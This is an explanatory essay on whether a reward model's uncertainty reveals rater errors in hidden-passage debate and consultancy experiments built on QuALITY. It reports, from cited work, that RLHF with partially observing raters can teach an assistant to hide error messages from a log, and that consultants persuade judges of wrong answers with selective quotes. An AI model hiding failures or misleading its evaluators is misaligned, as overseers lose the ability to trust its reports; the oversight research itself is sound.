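# Hidden-Passage Rater Experiments as a Test of Reward-Model Uncertainty

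## Asking raters about a story they cannot read

Researchers use hidden-passage experiments to study how people can oversee AI systems that know more than they do. A rater answers multiple-choice questions about a story they cannot read, relying on arguments and short quotes from people or language models that have read it. The experimenters have the correct answers, so they know which questions the rater got wrong. In a related group of experiments, the rater can open the story but has too little time to read it. Most experiments of both kinds take their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions on long stories and articles.

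*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reprints in full a session that shows how a rater, called the judge in the paper, can go wrong. The story was "The Avenger", in which Robert, an artificial superhuman, kills the scientist Peter. The judge had to decide whether a reader who finishes the story understands the opening scene to mean that Robert feels emotion about the killing despite being logical, or that cold logic has won him over completely. The judge started at 50/50. One debater defended the emotional reading and quoted a line about a tear on the narrator's cheek. The other quoted Robert calling himself "a being of logic" who does not comprehend hate, fear, joy or love. The judge stopped after this single exchange and put 70% on cold logic, but the emotional reading was correct according to the answer key.

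Suppose a developer collected several thousand picks like this one and used them to train a reward model, which learns to score answers the way the raters would. If the model were less certain about "The Avenger" than about the questions the judges got right, the developer could use that uncertainty to find rater mistakes where no answer key exists, and send those items back for a closer look. If it weren't, the model would reproduce the mistakes as confidently as the correct picks. The hidden-passage experiments were designed to test which oversight methods help a judge find the truth, but their data can also be used to answer this question because they record fallible raters' picks alongside the right answers.

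### What a reward model learns from a pick

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of adjusting a language model to what people want. People score or compare the model's outputs, developers train a reward model to imitate those judgments, and the reward model's scores are then used to train the language model. Michael and colleagues point out that where annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

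In the usual version, the reward model reads a question together with a candidate answer and returns a single number, r. For two answers A and B, the gap between their scores gives a predicted probability that the rater picks A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater picks A. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual picks more probable.

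This procedure doesn't use the answer key. The judge's verdict on "The Avenger" enters the training data as "cold logic preferred to emotion", in the same form as a correct pick, and training raises the score for cold logic. The judge's 70% is normally discarded too, since the standard method keeps only which answer won. So if the reward model becomes less certain about this item, the cause must be in the other items, for instance because judges decided similar questions in conflicting ways or because few training examples resemble it. Statisticians call uncertainty from noisy labels aleatoric and uncertainty from too little data epistemic.

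### Sandwiching, and an answer key in place of experts

The hidden-passage experiments grew out of a proposal by Cotra (2021) in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, which used medical advice as its example. The large language model GPT-3 was trained on a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but when asked for advice it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model contains could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

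Nobody can easily check the result with real patients, so Cotra suggested picking tasks where somebody can. In this approach, called sandwiching, the model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another, and the less capable group has to produce training signals as good as those of the more capable group. In one example, people who cannot code supervise a model that writes short programs. In another, people fluent in only one language supervise a model that translates between English and French. She also listed what might help the weaker group, such as models that explain technical terms, splitting a problem among many people, and ways to separate the raters' good judgments from their mistakes. A reward model that became uncertain where its raters had erred would help with the last of these.

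Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design and ran a small first trial of it. Until the non-experts are satisfied with the model, they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts take part only at the end of a cycle, when they judge how well the non-experts did. Excluding them until then is meant to make the experiment realistic, because nobody will be able to provide the answers when people supervise systems that outperform every expert.

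In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by leaving out the experts. They used multiple-choice datasets, which already have answer keys against which the experimenters can score the non-experts. A key can replace the experts because it is in effect a store of expert judgments, collected earlier, on questions with one defensible answer. Bowman and colleagues note that without live experts it is harder to measure the best performance that careful expert supervision could have drawn from the model. This matters little for a study of reward-model uncertainty, which compares the rater's pick with the correct answer on each item, because the key already supplies correct answers for thousands of items. For long-form answers in economics, one of Cotra's other examples, graders would have to read every answer.

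### How Pang and colleagues built QuALITY

All of this depends heavily on the answer key. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* to test whether language models can understand a long text as a whole. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, to read texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and write ten four-option questions on each. Two writers worked on every text. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

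Untimed validators read the whole text and answered all twenty questions about it. Three validators answered each training-set question, and five answered each question in the development and test sets. They also marked whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader needs to answer it, and which of the options they had rejected was the best "distractor", or most tempting wrong answer. The answer key came from a majority vote over the validators' answers and the question writer's own. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that had no strict majority or that most validators found ambiguous or unanswerable, and kept 6,737 of 7,620.

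Five further readers answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and options for as long as they liked before pressing a button that showed the text for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose. They got 48.2% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Questions that most of these readers got wrong went into QuALITY-HARD, which has 3,360 questions, just under half of the dataset. Writers earned a bonus for each valid question in that subset.

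The HARD subset mixes two kinds of rater error. A question can be HARD because a quick look at the text misleads people, or because it gives them no useful information and they guess. Five people who guess at random among four options fail to reach a correct majority about 90% of the time.

To estimate how well people do with full access to the story, Pang and colleagues had three new annotators answer each of 367 questions. The majority vote matched the key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones. Later experimenters treat that 89% as a floor for what an expert would achieve, because they filter the questions further. Michael and colleagues keep only HARD questions about Gutenberg stories that every untimed validator answered correctly, as do Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Michael and colleagues also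 drop questions that can be answered from a sentence or two of the story. Both teams cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor. The choice of distractor is somewhat noisy, since validators agreed only weakly on which wrong option was most tempting. Pang and colleagues have not published the test set's answers, so only 1,929 HARD questions on Gutenberg stories are available before further filtering.

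The answer key itself has errors. One question in the debates of Michael and colleagues asks for the specialties of the Red Doctor and the Green Doctor in the story "Rx", with the options "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". Both options are false, because the story gives the specialties as medicine and surgery, as one debater showed with a quote. The judge, who leaned towards "Unknown", was still recorded as correct. After each session, Michael and colleagues asked their debaters whether the marked answer was right. The debaters called it arguable 10% of the time and more wrong than right 3% of the time, from which the researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark for models that read long texts, reuses 202 QuALITY questions, and its developers also found annotation errors that they had to correct or delete.

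Even if the answer key is wrong on only a few per cent of items, those items can make up a much larger share of the apparent mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, and a judge disagrees with it on all three for good reasons but makes real mistakes on 15 of the other 97. Then 3 of the 18 recorded mistakes, or one in six, are not mistakes. A reward model that was right to stay confident on such an item would be marked as failing.

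### Hidden passages, short looks and quotes

Experimenters can keep a rater from reading the whole story in two ways. In the time-limited design, the rater may open the text but doesn't have time to finish it. Pang and colleagues gave readers 45 seconds. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and provided a chat assistant in one condition. In the hidden-passage design, the rater never sees the text. The name comes from Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), which calls its version of the task "Hidden Passage QuALITY".

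The designs lead to mistakes for different reasons. A hurried reader errs mainly because a search missed something or the assistant was mistaken. A judge who never sees the passage gets all the evidence from someone assigned an answer to defend, so the judge's errors often result from deliberate persuasion.

Experimenters usually arrange that persuasion as a debate or a consultancy. In a debate, two debaters who know the story argue for opposite answers. Michael and colleagues had the debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's and then take turns, while the judge asked questions and decided when to stop. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds and also ran an interactive version in which the judge could comment after each round. Radhakrishnan's debaters each wrote a single statement and never saw the opponent's. In a consultancy, one expert, the consultant,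 argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random and meant the setup as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one rater deals with one source that may be lying. Khan and colleagues ran each question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, to get two picks on the same question under opposite pressure.

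Debaters support their arguments with quotes from the story. The judge has no other way to catch an invented quote, so software checks each one against the story and marks it as verified if the words match. Khan and colleagues, like Radhakrishnan, told their judges to trust only verified quotes. Radhakrishnan's check was so strict that even an accidental copying error left a quote unverified. He set no limit on how much a debater could quote, while Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 250 characters per turn, so a full round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

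Verifying a quote proves only that its words are in the story, not what the surrounding text says. Michael and colleagues ran the same question in several formats. In one case, based on "The Cool War," a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge has to decide whether he wants them as scapegoats for his own plans (correct) or wants them to make trouble for the Americans. In the consultancy, the consultant argued for the second answer and quoted a genuine line of Pashkov's, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After eleven turns, the judge wrote that evidence might be hidden but still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence. In the debate, the opponent supplied the missing evidence, a sentence in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. For the same question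 and options, the consultancy would have given a reward model a wrong training label, while the debate would have given it a correct one.

### Why the stories are fiction

If the question had been about a real arms deal, both judges would have had opinions about Cuba and the Cold War, but they have few opinions to bring to a made-up story. Michael and colleagues asked judges for their probabilities before any argument began. The answers were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. If a judge starts near 50% and ends up wrong, what the experiment supplied moved them there, and the experimenters control most of that: how much text the judge sees, who argues, and for which side. In Cotra's medical example, the raters would arrive with beliefs about illness that no experimenter has measured. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that because their judges start without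 strong views, the results don't show how raters with strong views behave.

Raters can also do better than chance without reading the story, so even starting odds don't quite mean that they know nothing. Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues who saw only a question and its two options picked correctly 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Radhakrishnan's "blind" model judge, a version of Anthropic's Claude 2, got about 67% right on a less heavily filtered set of questions. Language models have an extra advantage because the Gutenberg texts are public and may well have been in their training data. People work from the wording. Before one consultancy on a story called "Muck Man", the judge reasoned that one option seemed likelier in general but the other was too clever for a question writer to have invented as a wrong answer, and started at 45/55.

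A reward model can pick up the same cues. Pang and colleagues trained a mid-sized language model, DeBERTaV3-large, to answer from the question and the four options alone. Its accuracy was 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the HARD questions, where chance is 25%. A reward model trained on judges' picks may therefore partly learn how right answers tend to sound, and when a judge was misled, those cues can favor a different answer from the one the judge picked.

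## What a reward model's uncertainty can register when its raters were wrong

Training pushes a reward model towards any cue that helps it predict the rater's pick, whether or not the cue has anything to do with the story. This follows from the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a comparison in which the rater picked answer w, the standard loss is

loss = −log P(w)

Here P(w) is the probability the reward model gives that pick, calculated from the gap between the two scores using the Bradley-Terry formula. A pick adds 0.11 to the loss if the reward model gave it a 90% probability, and 2.30 if the probability was 10%.

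Now suppose many raters compare the same two answers, and a share q of them picks A. If the model gives A the probability p, its average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is zero only at p = q, so the model does best when p matches the share of raters who pick A. The gap between the two scores is then log(q / (1 − q)). The calculation does not depend on which answer is true. The same holds for every strictly proper loss, because its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the actual distribution of the labels, as Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) explain in *Position*.

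Real datasets rarely have many raters per item, so a reward model has to pool items that it represents similarly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, multiplying the predicted and actual pick frequencies by those features gives the same average at the best fit. For example, if the features include the length of an answer's supporting quote, the model correctly predicts the raters' response to long quotes on average, though it can be far off for a particular story.

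Developers usually accept this because they expect the average to be right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common assumption that each response has a fixed probability of beating another under some idealized process, and that disagreement among raters is noise around it. On that assumption, adding raters brings the estimate closer to the truth. The assumption fails when judges cannot read the story. If a hundred judges saw the quotes that misled the judge of "The Avenger", most of them might make the same mistake, and the average would be wrong.

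### Noisy labels and disagreeing models

A prediction near 50% can mean that raters split on such items (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the model has seen few of them (epistemic uncertainty). In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried to separate the two by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and comparing their predictions.

The usual measure is entropy. For a probability p it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. If the models in the ensemble give the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, with mean p̄, the entropy of the mean splits exactly:

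H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy, the average of H(pᵢ), measures how uncertain the individual models' predictions are. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this counts as aleatoric because fixing one model removes uncertainty about which model is right, so the remaining entropy must come from the outcome itself. The mutual information is the epistemic part. It equals the average divergence of the models' predictions from their mean, and is zero when the predictions are all the same.

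Suppose ten reward models judge two items. On the first item, all ten give answer A a probability of 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, the expected entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. On the second item, five models give A a probability of 0.9 and five give it 0.1. The mean is again 0.5 and the total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but each model's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

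Some researchers split the variance instead, so that p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) plus the variance of the pᵢ. For the second item, this gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers this split because mutual information lacks some desirable properties, such as reaching its maximum under complete ignorance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) similarly objects that mutual information measures divergence between models rather than ignorance. This matters for rater errors because ten models trained on the picks of the same misled raters can all be wrong in the same way, in which case their mutual information is zero.

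### Close calls, confident errors and mistakes in the key

A judge's pick may differ from the answer key for one of three reasons. In a close-call error, the judge was near 50/50 and happened to choose the wrong side. In a confident error, the judge was sure but wrong, usually because someone had misled them. In the third case, the judge was right and the key was wrong.

Judges will probably split on close calls. The model's best prediction is then near 0.5, and the expected entropy is near 1 bit however much data there is. Given enough data, the ensemble's models all predict 0.5, so their disagreement is low. Entropy can therefore identify questions on which judges were guessing, but not which guesses were wrong, because about half of the guesses are right and those items have the same entropy.

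Even this depends on how judges' doubt affects their picks. A judge who puts 55% on an answer will normally pick it when forced to choose. If a hundred judges all lean 55% towards the same answer, the data contain a hundred identical picks, and the reward model learns to be nearly certain even though each judge was close to undecided. The labels reflect doubt only when judges lean in different directions or sometimes pick against their own lean. Where experimenters recorded the judges' probabilities, as Michael and colleagues did, a developer could avoid this problem by training on the 55%, since the loss accepts any q between 0 and 1.

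Confident errors produce consistent labels. If the training data contain plenty of similar items, expected entropy and ensemble disagreement are both low, just as they are on easy questions that judges got right. Disagreement could still be high if the judge fell for something unusual, such as a debating trick that occurs in only a few transcripts, because models extrapolate differently when they have few examples to learn from. But that disagreement would be caused by the item's rarity, and rare items that judges got right would show it too.

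Mistakes in the answer key can distort the result in either direction. Some make justified confidence look like a failure, but the "Rx" question, where both options were false, could have the opposite effect. Raters with no true answer to find may well split, which makes the entropy high and counts about half of their picks as errors. The model then counts as detecting mistakes the raters could not have avoided.

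A single summary score can hide these differences. The usual one is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 means no information. Suppose judges answer 100 questions. Twenty are close calls, and the judges get ten of those right. They are confident on the other 80 and get 70 right. If entropy is high on every close call and equally low on everything else, the AUROC is 0.69. This suggests moderate success, even though the ten confident errors have the same entropy as the 70 confident correct answers. An analyst would have to score the two kinds of error separately to notice this.

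### When 90 of 100 raters choose the false answer

Suppose the training data contain 100 pairs that a reward model can't distinguish from one another, and in 90 of them the rater chose the false answer. For the next such pair, the model predicts a probability of about 0.9 that a rater will choose the false answer. The entropy of that prediction is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for pairs on which raters split evenly. By this measure, the model is more certain about pairs that raters usually got wrong than about pairs they got wrong half the time.

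The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the experimenters drew a new sample of 100 raters. For a share p among n raters, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.03 for the lopsided group and 0.05 for the even one. A researcher could also work on the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)), the scale of the gap between the two reward scores. There the standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)), or 0.33 for the lopsided group and 0.20 for the even one. The ranking reverses because the curve from score gap to probability flattens towards its ends. A small change in the gap moves the probability by 0.09 times as much near 0.9 and 0.25 times as much at 0.5.

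| Measure, with 100 similar pairs | 90 pick the false answer | 50 pick each answer | 90 pick the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Standard error, probability scale | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Standard error, logit scale | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information (bits) | about 0.007 | about 0.007 | about 0.007 |

Mutual information is the same for all three groups. When the spread is small, it is roughly the variance divided by 2p(1 − p), in nats. The variance is p(1 − p)/n, so p cancels and leaves 1/(2n), which depends only on n, the number of similar pairs.

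Researchers measure uncertainty on different scales. Gleave and Irving use the variance of the models' probabilities, and so do Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, whose models score the steps of mathematical solutions. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measure how much the reward scores vary across ten identically configured models. They also report the variance of the gap between two responses' scores, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change its predictions. Using different scales on the same ensemble and data, one researcher could conclude that misled raters lower a reward model's uncertainty and another that they raise it.

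Using the logit scale would still not identify the misled raters, because the first and last columns of the table are identical. The numbers depend on how the picks divide and don't change when the true and false answers swap places. Every lopsided item looks uncertain on this scale, and the judges got most of them right. Ranking items this way would lower the AUROC in the 100-question example above from 0.69 to 0.31.

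More data of the same kind makes the problem worse, because the model correctly becomes more confident that raters choose the false answer. With 10,000 similar pairs and the same 90% share, the standard errors fall to 0.003 and 0.033, while the entropy stays at 0.47 bits.

The way developers build an ensemble determines how much of the standard error it captures. Jiménez and colleagues point out that models trained on the same data with different random seeds vary only because of the training procedure, so they miss the variation that a new sample would bring. In the example, every such model trains on the same 90 picks out of 100, and if training works well, they all predict about 0.9. Gleave and Irving therefore also varied the data, randomly giving each pair a weight of two or zero for each model. In the example, that would spread the predictions by about 0.03, in line with the standard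 error.

Jiménez and colleagues also show that when a model fits the data badly in a systematic way, the error inflates the aleatoric estimate while the epistemic estimate can stay low. An experimenter could mistake the higher aleatoric estimate for a sign that the model had detected the raters' mistake. For example, a reward model too constrained to follow its raters might predict 0.75 where 90% of them chose the false answer. Its entropy would rise to 0.81 bits because of the bad fit, not because of anything in the story. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out picks would reveal the bad fit in this example, but only the answer key can reveal the raters' shared mistake, because that mistake is part of the distribution the model is supposed to learn.

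### Giving the reward model the passage

So far the reward model has had only the picks and whatever the judges saw. In a hidden-passage experiment, the judges see a transcript containing the question, the two options, the arguments and the quotes. The transcript of the consultancy on "The Cool War" left out the invoice in the stolen car, so the same transcript could have come from a different story in which the consultant was right. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study the general form of this problem in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Two situations can look the same but have different rewards, and a reward model that uses only the current observation cannot distinguish them. They bound the error of a learner that tries to infer the hidden situation. One term in the bound comes from sampling and shrinks with more comparisons. Another comes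 from flaws in the learner's model of the situation, and more comparisons don't remove it.

A developer who has the stories can add the passage to the reward model's input. The input would then include the sentence about the invoice, so a pick that contradicts the story would at least be detectable. It is much harder to say whether this would make the model less certain.

The argument that uncertainty would register the judges' errors starts from the fact that a reward model usually begins as a language model that can already read a story and answer questions about it. If judges are right 80% of the time, picking the answer the text supports is a simple rule that fits most of the labels. Some models in an ensemble might learn to rely on this rule, while others rely on signs of persuasiveness, such as a well-chosen quote or a confident tone. Both groups predict the same pick when the persuasive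 answer is also the true one, but they predict opposite picks when a debater has misled the judge, as in the earlier example where five models gave 0.9 and five gave 0.1. The mutual information would then rise from near zero to about half a bit.

Against this, the judge never saw the passage. Once the reward model has the complete transcript, the passage adds no information about what the judge will pick:

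P(pick | transcript, passage) = P(pick | transcript)

With unlimited data, a model that ignores the story therefore achieves the lowest possible loss. Its advantage can be large. If judges are right 80% of the time, a model that relies only on the story and assigns the true answer a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.72 bits. A model that has learned what persuades judges, and predicts their picks with 95% accuracy and matching confidence, has an average loss of 0.29 bits. Training would favor the second model even though it can't help detect when persuasion led judges to a wrong answer.

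The second argument is stronger for large datasets. The first could plausibly hold only when data are scarce and the models differ in what they rely on. The models in an ensemble may not differ enough, since developers usually start them all from the same language model. Gleave and Irving suspected that this similarity limited their ensemble.

If the reward model is given the passage, the question and the options but not the debate transcript, the passage becomes its best guide to the judges' picks. It might then assign the true answer a probability of about 0.8 on every question, including those where judges were misled. It would be right on those questions but no less certain about them than about the rest. An analyst could still find likely mistakes by looking for picks that contradict the model's prediction, but this doesn't use the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty would help only if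 the errors cluster in a type of question that the model can recognize, such as those that turn on a character's hidden motive. If judges were right only 60% of the time on such questions, for example, the model's entropy on them would rise from 0.72 to 0.97 bits.

### When labels cannot recover the true reward

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happened. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, forms a belief B about the true situation behind it, and judges the observation by its expected value under that belief. If G is the true value of each situation, they write this expected value as (B·G)(o). The rater prefers o to o′ with probability

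P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))))

where β measures how reliably the rater picks the option that seems better to them.

In a QuALITY question, we can assign a correct answer the value 1 and an incorrect one 0, so an answer's expected value is the judge's probability that it is correct. For "The Avenger", these probabilities were 0.7 for cold logic and 0.3 for emotion, while the true values were 0 and 1. With β at about 5.5, judges with these beliefs would choose cold logic 90% of the time, as in the 90-of-100 example, even though they were only moderately convinced.

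Standard RLHF assumes that raters saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each situation always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, RLHF learns how good the situations looked to the raters. They call the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value the overestimation error, which is 0.7 for cold logic. A language model trained on such a reward has an incentive to increase that error. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log, and if the user tends to take a clean log as a sign of success, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its failures.

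The proof covers what the reward model learns and does not directly address its uncertainty, but it has a consequence for ensembles. If unlimited data lead every model to the same reward, their disagreement disappears while the overestimation error of 0.7 remains. Debates don't quite fit the assumption, since debaters can argue the same question in different ways. The conclusion still applies to a reward model that sees the full transcript, because the transcript is the observation. Any disagreement among such models on items that misled the raters must come from limited data or imperfect training.

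Lang and colleagues then suppose that the developer knows exactly what raters believe on seeing each observation, and corrects for it. Sometimes this is enough to recover the true values, up to a constant that makes no difference, but sometimes it isn't, even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose a transcript fits two accounts of what happened, and raters consider them equally likely. The developer can learn only the answer's average value across the two accounts from the raters' choices. Values of 1 and 0 give an average of 0.5, and so do values of 0 and 1. In general, changing the values doesn't affect any choice if the change averages to zero under the raters' beliefs for every observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, counting only those that a reward function could produce, and show that the true values can be recovered if and only if this set contains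 only zero.

A second transcript can resolve the ambiguity if it leads to different beliefs. If it makes judges 80% sure of the first story and they now value the answer at 0.8, the answer must be worth 1 in the first story and 0 in the second, because no other pair of values fits both averages, 0.5 and 0.8. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a general condition of this kind for raters who report values directly. It describes situations by the features that raters care about, and shows that the ambiguity vanishes if combinations of the raters' beliefs can reproduce the features of every possible situation. Running each question in several formats, or with a consultant on each side, produces the required variety of beliefs. The developer would still need to know what those beliefs were, because a judge's stated probability of 70%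 gives the expected value of an answer but not which versions of the story the judge had in mind.

In a small test with simulated raters, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that corrects for the raters' beliefs. The corrected version produced the best behavior in three of four settings, and the standard version in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted remaining ambiguity there. They prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values, but only for cases without ambiguity. The simulated raters calculate expected values and choose by the formula above. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for people and probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

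Correcting for beliefs might also make ensemble disagreement more informative. If several sets of values explain the raters' picks equally well, separately trained models could learn different ones and disagree where the labels don't determine the answer. But models that start from the same language model may all learn the same set.

Lang and Forré distinguish raters who lack access to what happened from raters who see everything but cannot evaluate it, such as someone who reads a mathematical proof and cannot tell if it is correct. Hidden-passage judges are the first kind, so a reward model given the passage has information they lacked. Someone who cannot follow a proof already has the full text, so a reward model would have to be better at evaluating it than they are.

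## Raters given a short look at the passage

Lang and Forré's two kinds of rater don't quite cover raters with a time limit. These raters have the whole story on their screen and could evaluate it in half an hour, but they answer after reading only some of it, and usually nobody knows which part. Pang and colleagues gave such raters 45 seconds and no help. Four later studies allowed between 90 seconds and five minutes and added sometimes unreliable help, such as quotes, arguments for both options, a chat assistant, or a language model's defense of one answer.

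### Ninety seconds, with or without arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether hurried readers do better when they can read a short argument for each of two answers. They took questions from a draft version of QuALITY and kept one wrong option for each, requiring that at least three of the five timed readers had picked it or that most untimed readers had named it the best distractor. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for their assigned options in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotes. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge picked a correct option they had defended, and 50 cents for an incorrect one, which is harder to defend.

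One question is what shows the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The correct answer is that he doesn't expect people in a bar called the Kudos Room to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behavior at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer who argued for the wrong answer quoted a line saying that Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and concluded that he doesn't care about symbols of prestige. The quote supports that conclusion, but someone can want a more useful present without being humble.

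The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They could study the question for as long as they liked before opening the story, which started a 90-second timer. In one condition, workers got only the story. In a second, they also got the quotes, which they could click to jump to the right place in the text, and in a third they got both quotes and arguments. Three workers answered each question in each condition, and no worker saw the same question twice.

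Workers were more accurate when they saw quotes, but adding arguments to the quotes did not help further. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both timed and untimed readers. Workers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with quotes, and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. Accuracy on the other questions was also highest with quotes but no arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that two independent arguments were not enough because neither points out the flaws in the other. Later experiments with longer debates had better results.

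Workers who saw only the story got roughly three in ten answers wrong, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. The evidence that lack of time caused these errors is weak. The median worker in this condition submitted an answer after 69 seconds, with 21 seconds left. In a pilot, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. The pay may have encouraged quick answers, since workers earned 15 cents per task and another 40 cents if they were right.

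Because each question went through several conditions, a researcher could look for questions that workers got right with quotes alone and wrong with arguments. With only three workers per condition, chance produces many of these. Suppose arguments have no effect and each worker has a 30% chance of error on every question. Most workers would still be wrong with arguments and right without them on 17% of the questions, or about 250 of the 1,472 in the released data.

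A stricter rule would count only questions that all three workers got wrong with arguments and all three got right without them. If arguments make no difference and workers err independently with probability p, this happens with probability p³(1 − p)³. That is at most 1 in 64, however hard the question is, so chance would produce at most 23 such questions on average. A clearly larger number would be evidence that the arguments misled people, but the researcher would still have few errors to attribute to persuasion.

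A reward model trained on the arguments could learn from these picks to favor length and quotes. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of workers choosing its option by about 1.2 percentage points, and every extra quote raised it by 4.2 points. The arguments for wrong options were about as long as those for right ones, so length didn't indicate which option was right. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after finding them misleading.

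Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments on 112 passages, along with the quotes and the workers' judgments. They held back only the arguments on passages in QuALITY's unpublished test set. If every released question has three picks in each condition, the data contain about 13,000 picks, of which nearly 4,000 are wrong. The workers didn't state their confidence, so the only sign of doubt is whether the three workers who saw the same material agreed.

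Workers had 30 seconds to choose after the story disappeared, and the researchers counted those who didn't choose as wrong. Anyone who trains a reward model on these data should first remove these timeouts, because they contain no choice to learn from. The workers also found out after each question whether they had been right, and their accuracy rose by about four points with practice.

### A confidence slider and the option to abstain

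Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then hired writers to rebut the earlier arguments. They also recruited new judges, testing 32 freelancers in a pilot and keeping the 16 who performed best. Judges assessed each question twice, once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, with the story open and up to five minutes each time. For comparison, they also answered questions with only the quotes.

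Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first, the bonuses made abstaining the best choice for judges who were less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected, so Parrish and colleagues raised this threshold to 75% for later questions. They also reminded judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly.

| Help and incentive | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
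|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes, abstain below 60% | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| Quotes and arguments, abstain below 60% | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| Quotes, abstain below 75% | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| Quotes and arguments, abstain below 75% | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 18.0% |

The rebuttals hardly changed the error rates. When they excluded abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the arguments, the rebuttals or the incentive on accuracy. The differences in the table are therefore suggestive at best.

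These results still bear on whether raters tend to doubt the answers they get wrong. Among judges who saw only quotes, the stronger incentive raised abstentions by 15 points. If the questions were about equally hard before and after the change, about 23% of the answers these judges gave up were wrong, compared with 19% of all their answers before, so they withdrew right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. On the same assumption, about 37% of the answers given up by judges who saw arguments were wrong, compared with 22% before. This would suggest that many of the errors made with arguments were close calls, which a reward model could learn to treat as uncertain if its labels included the judges' doubt.

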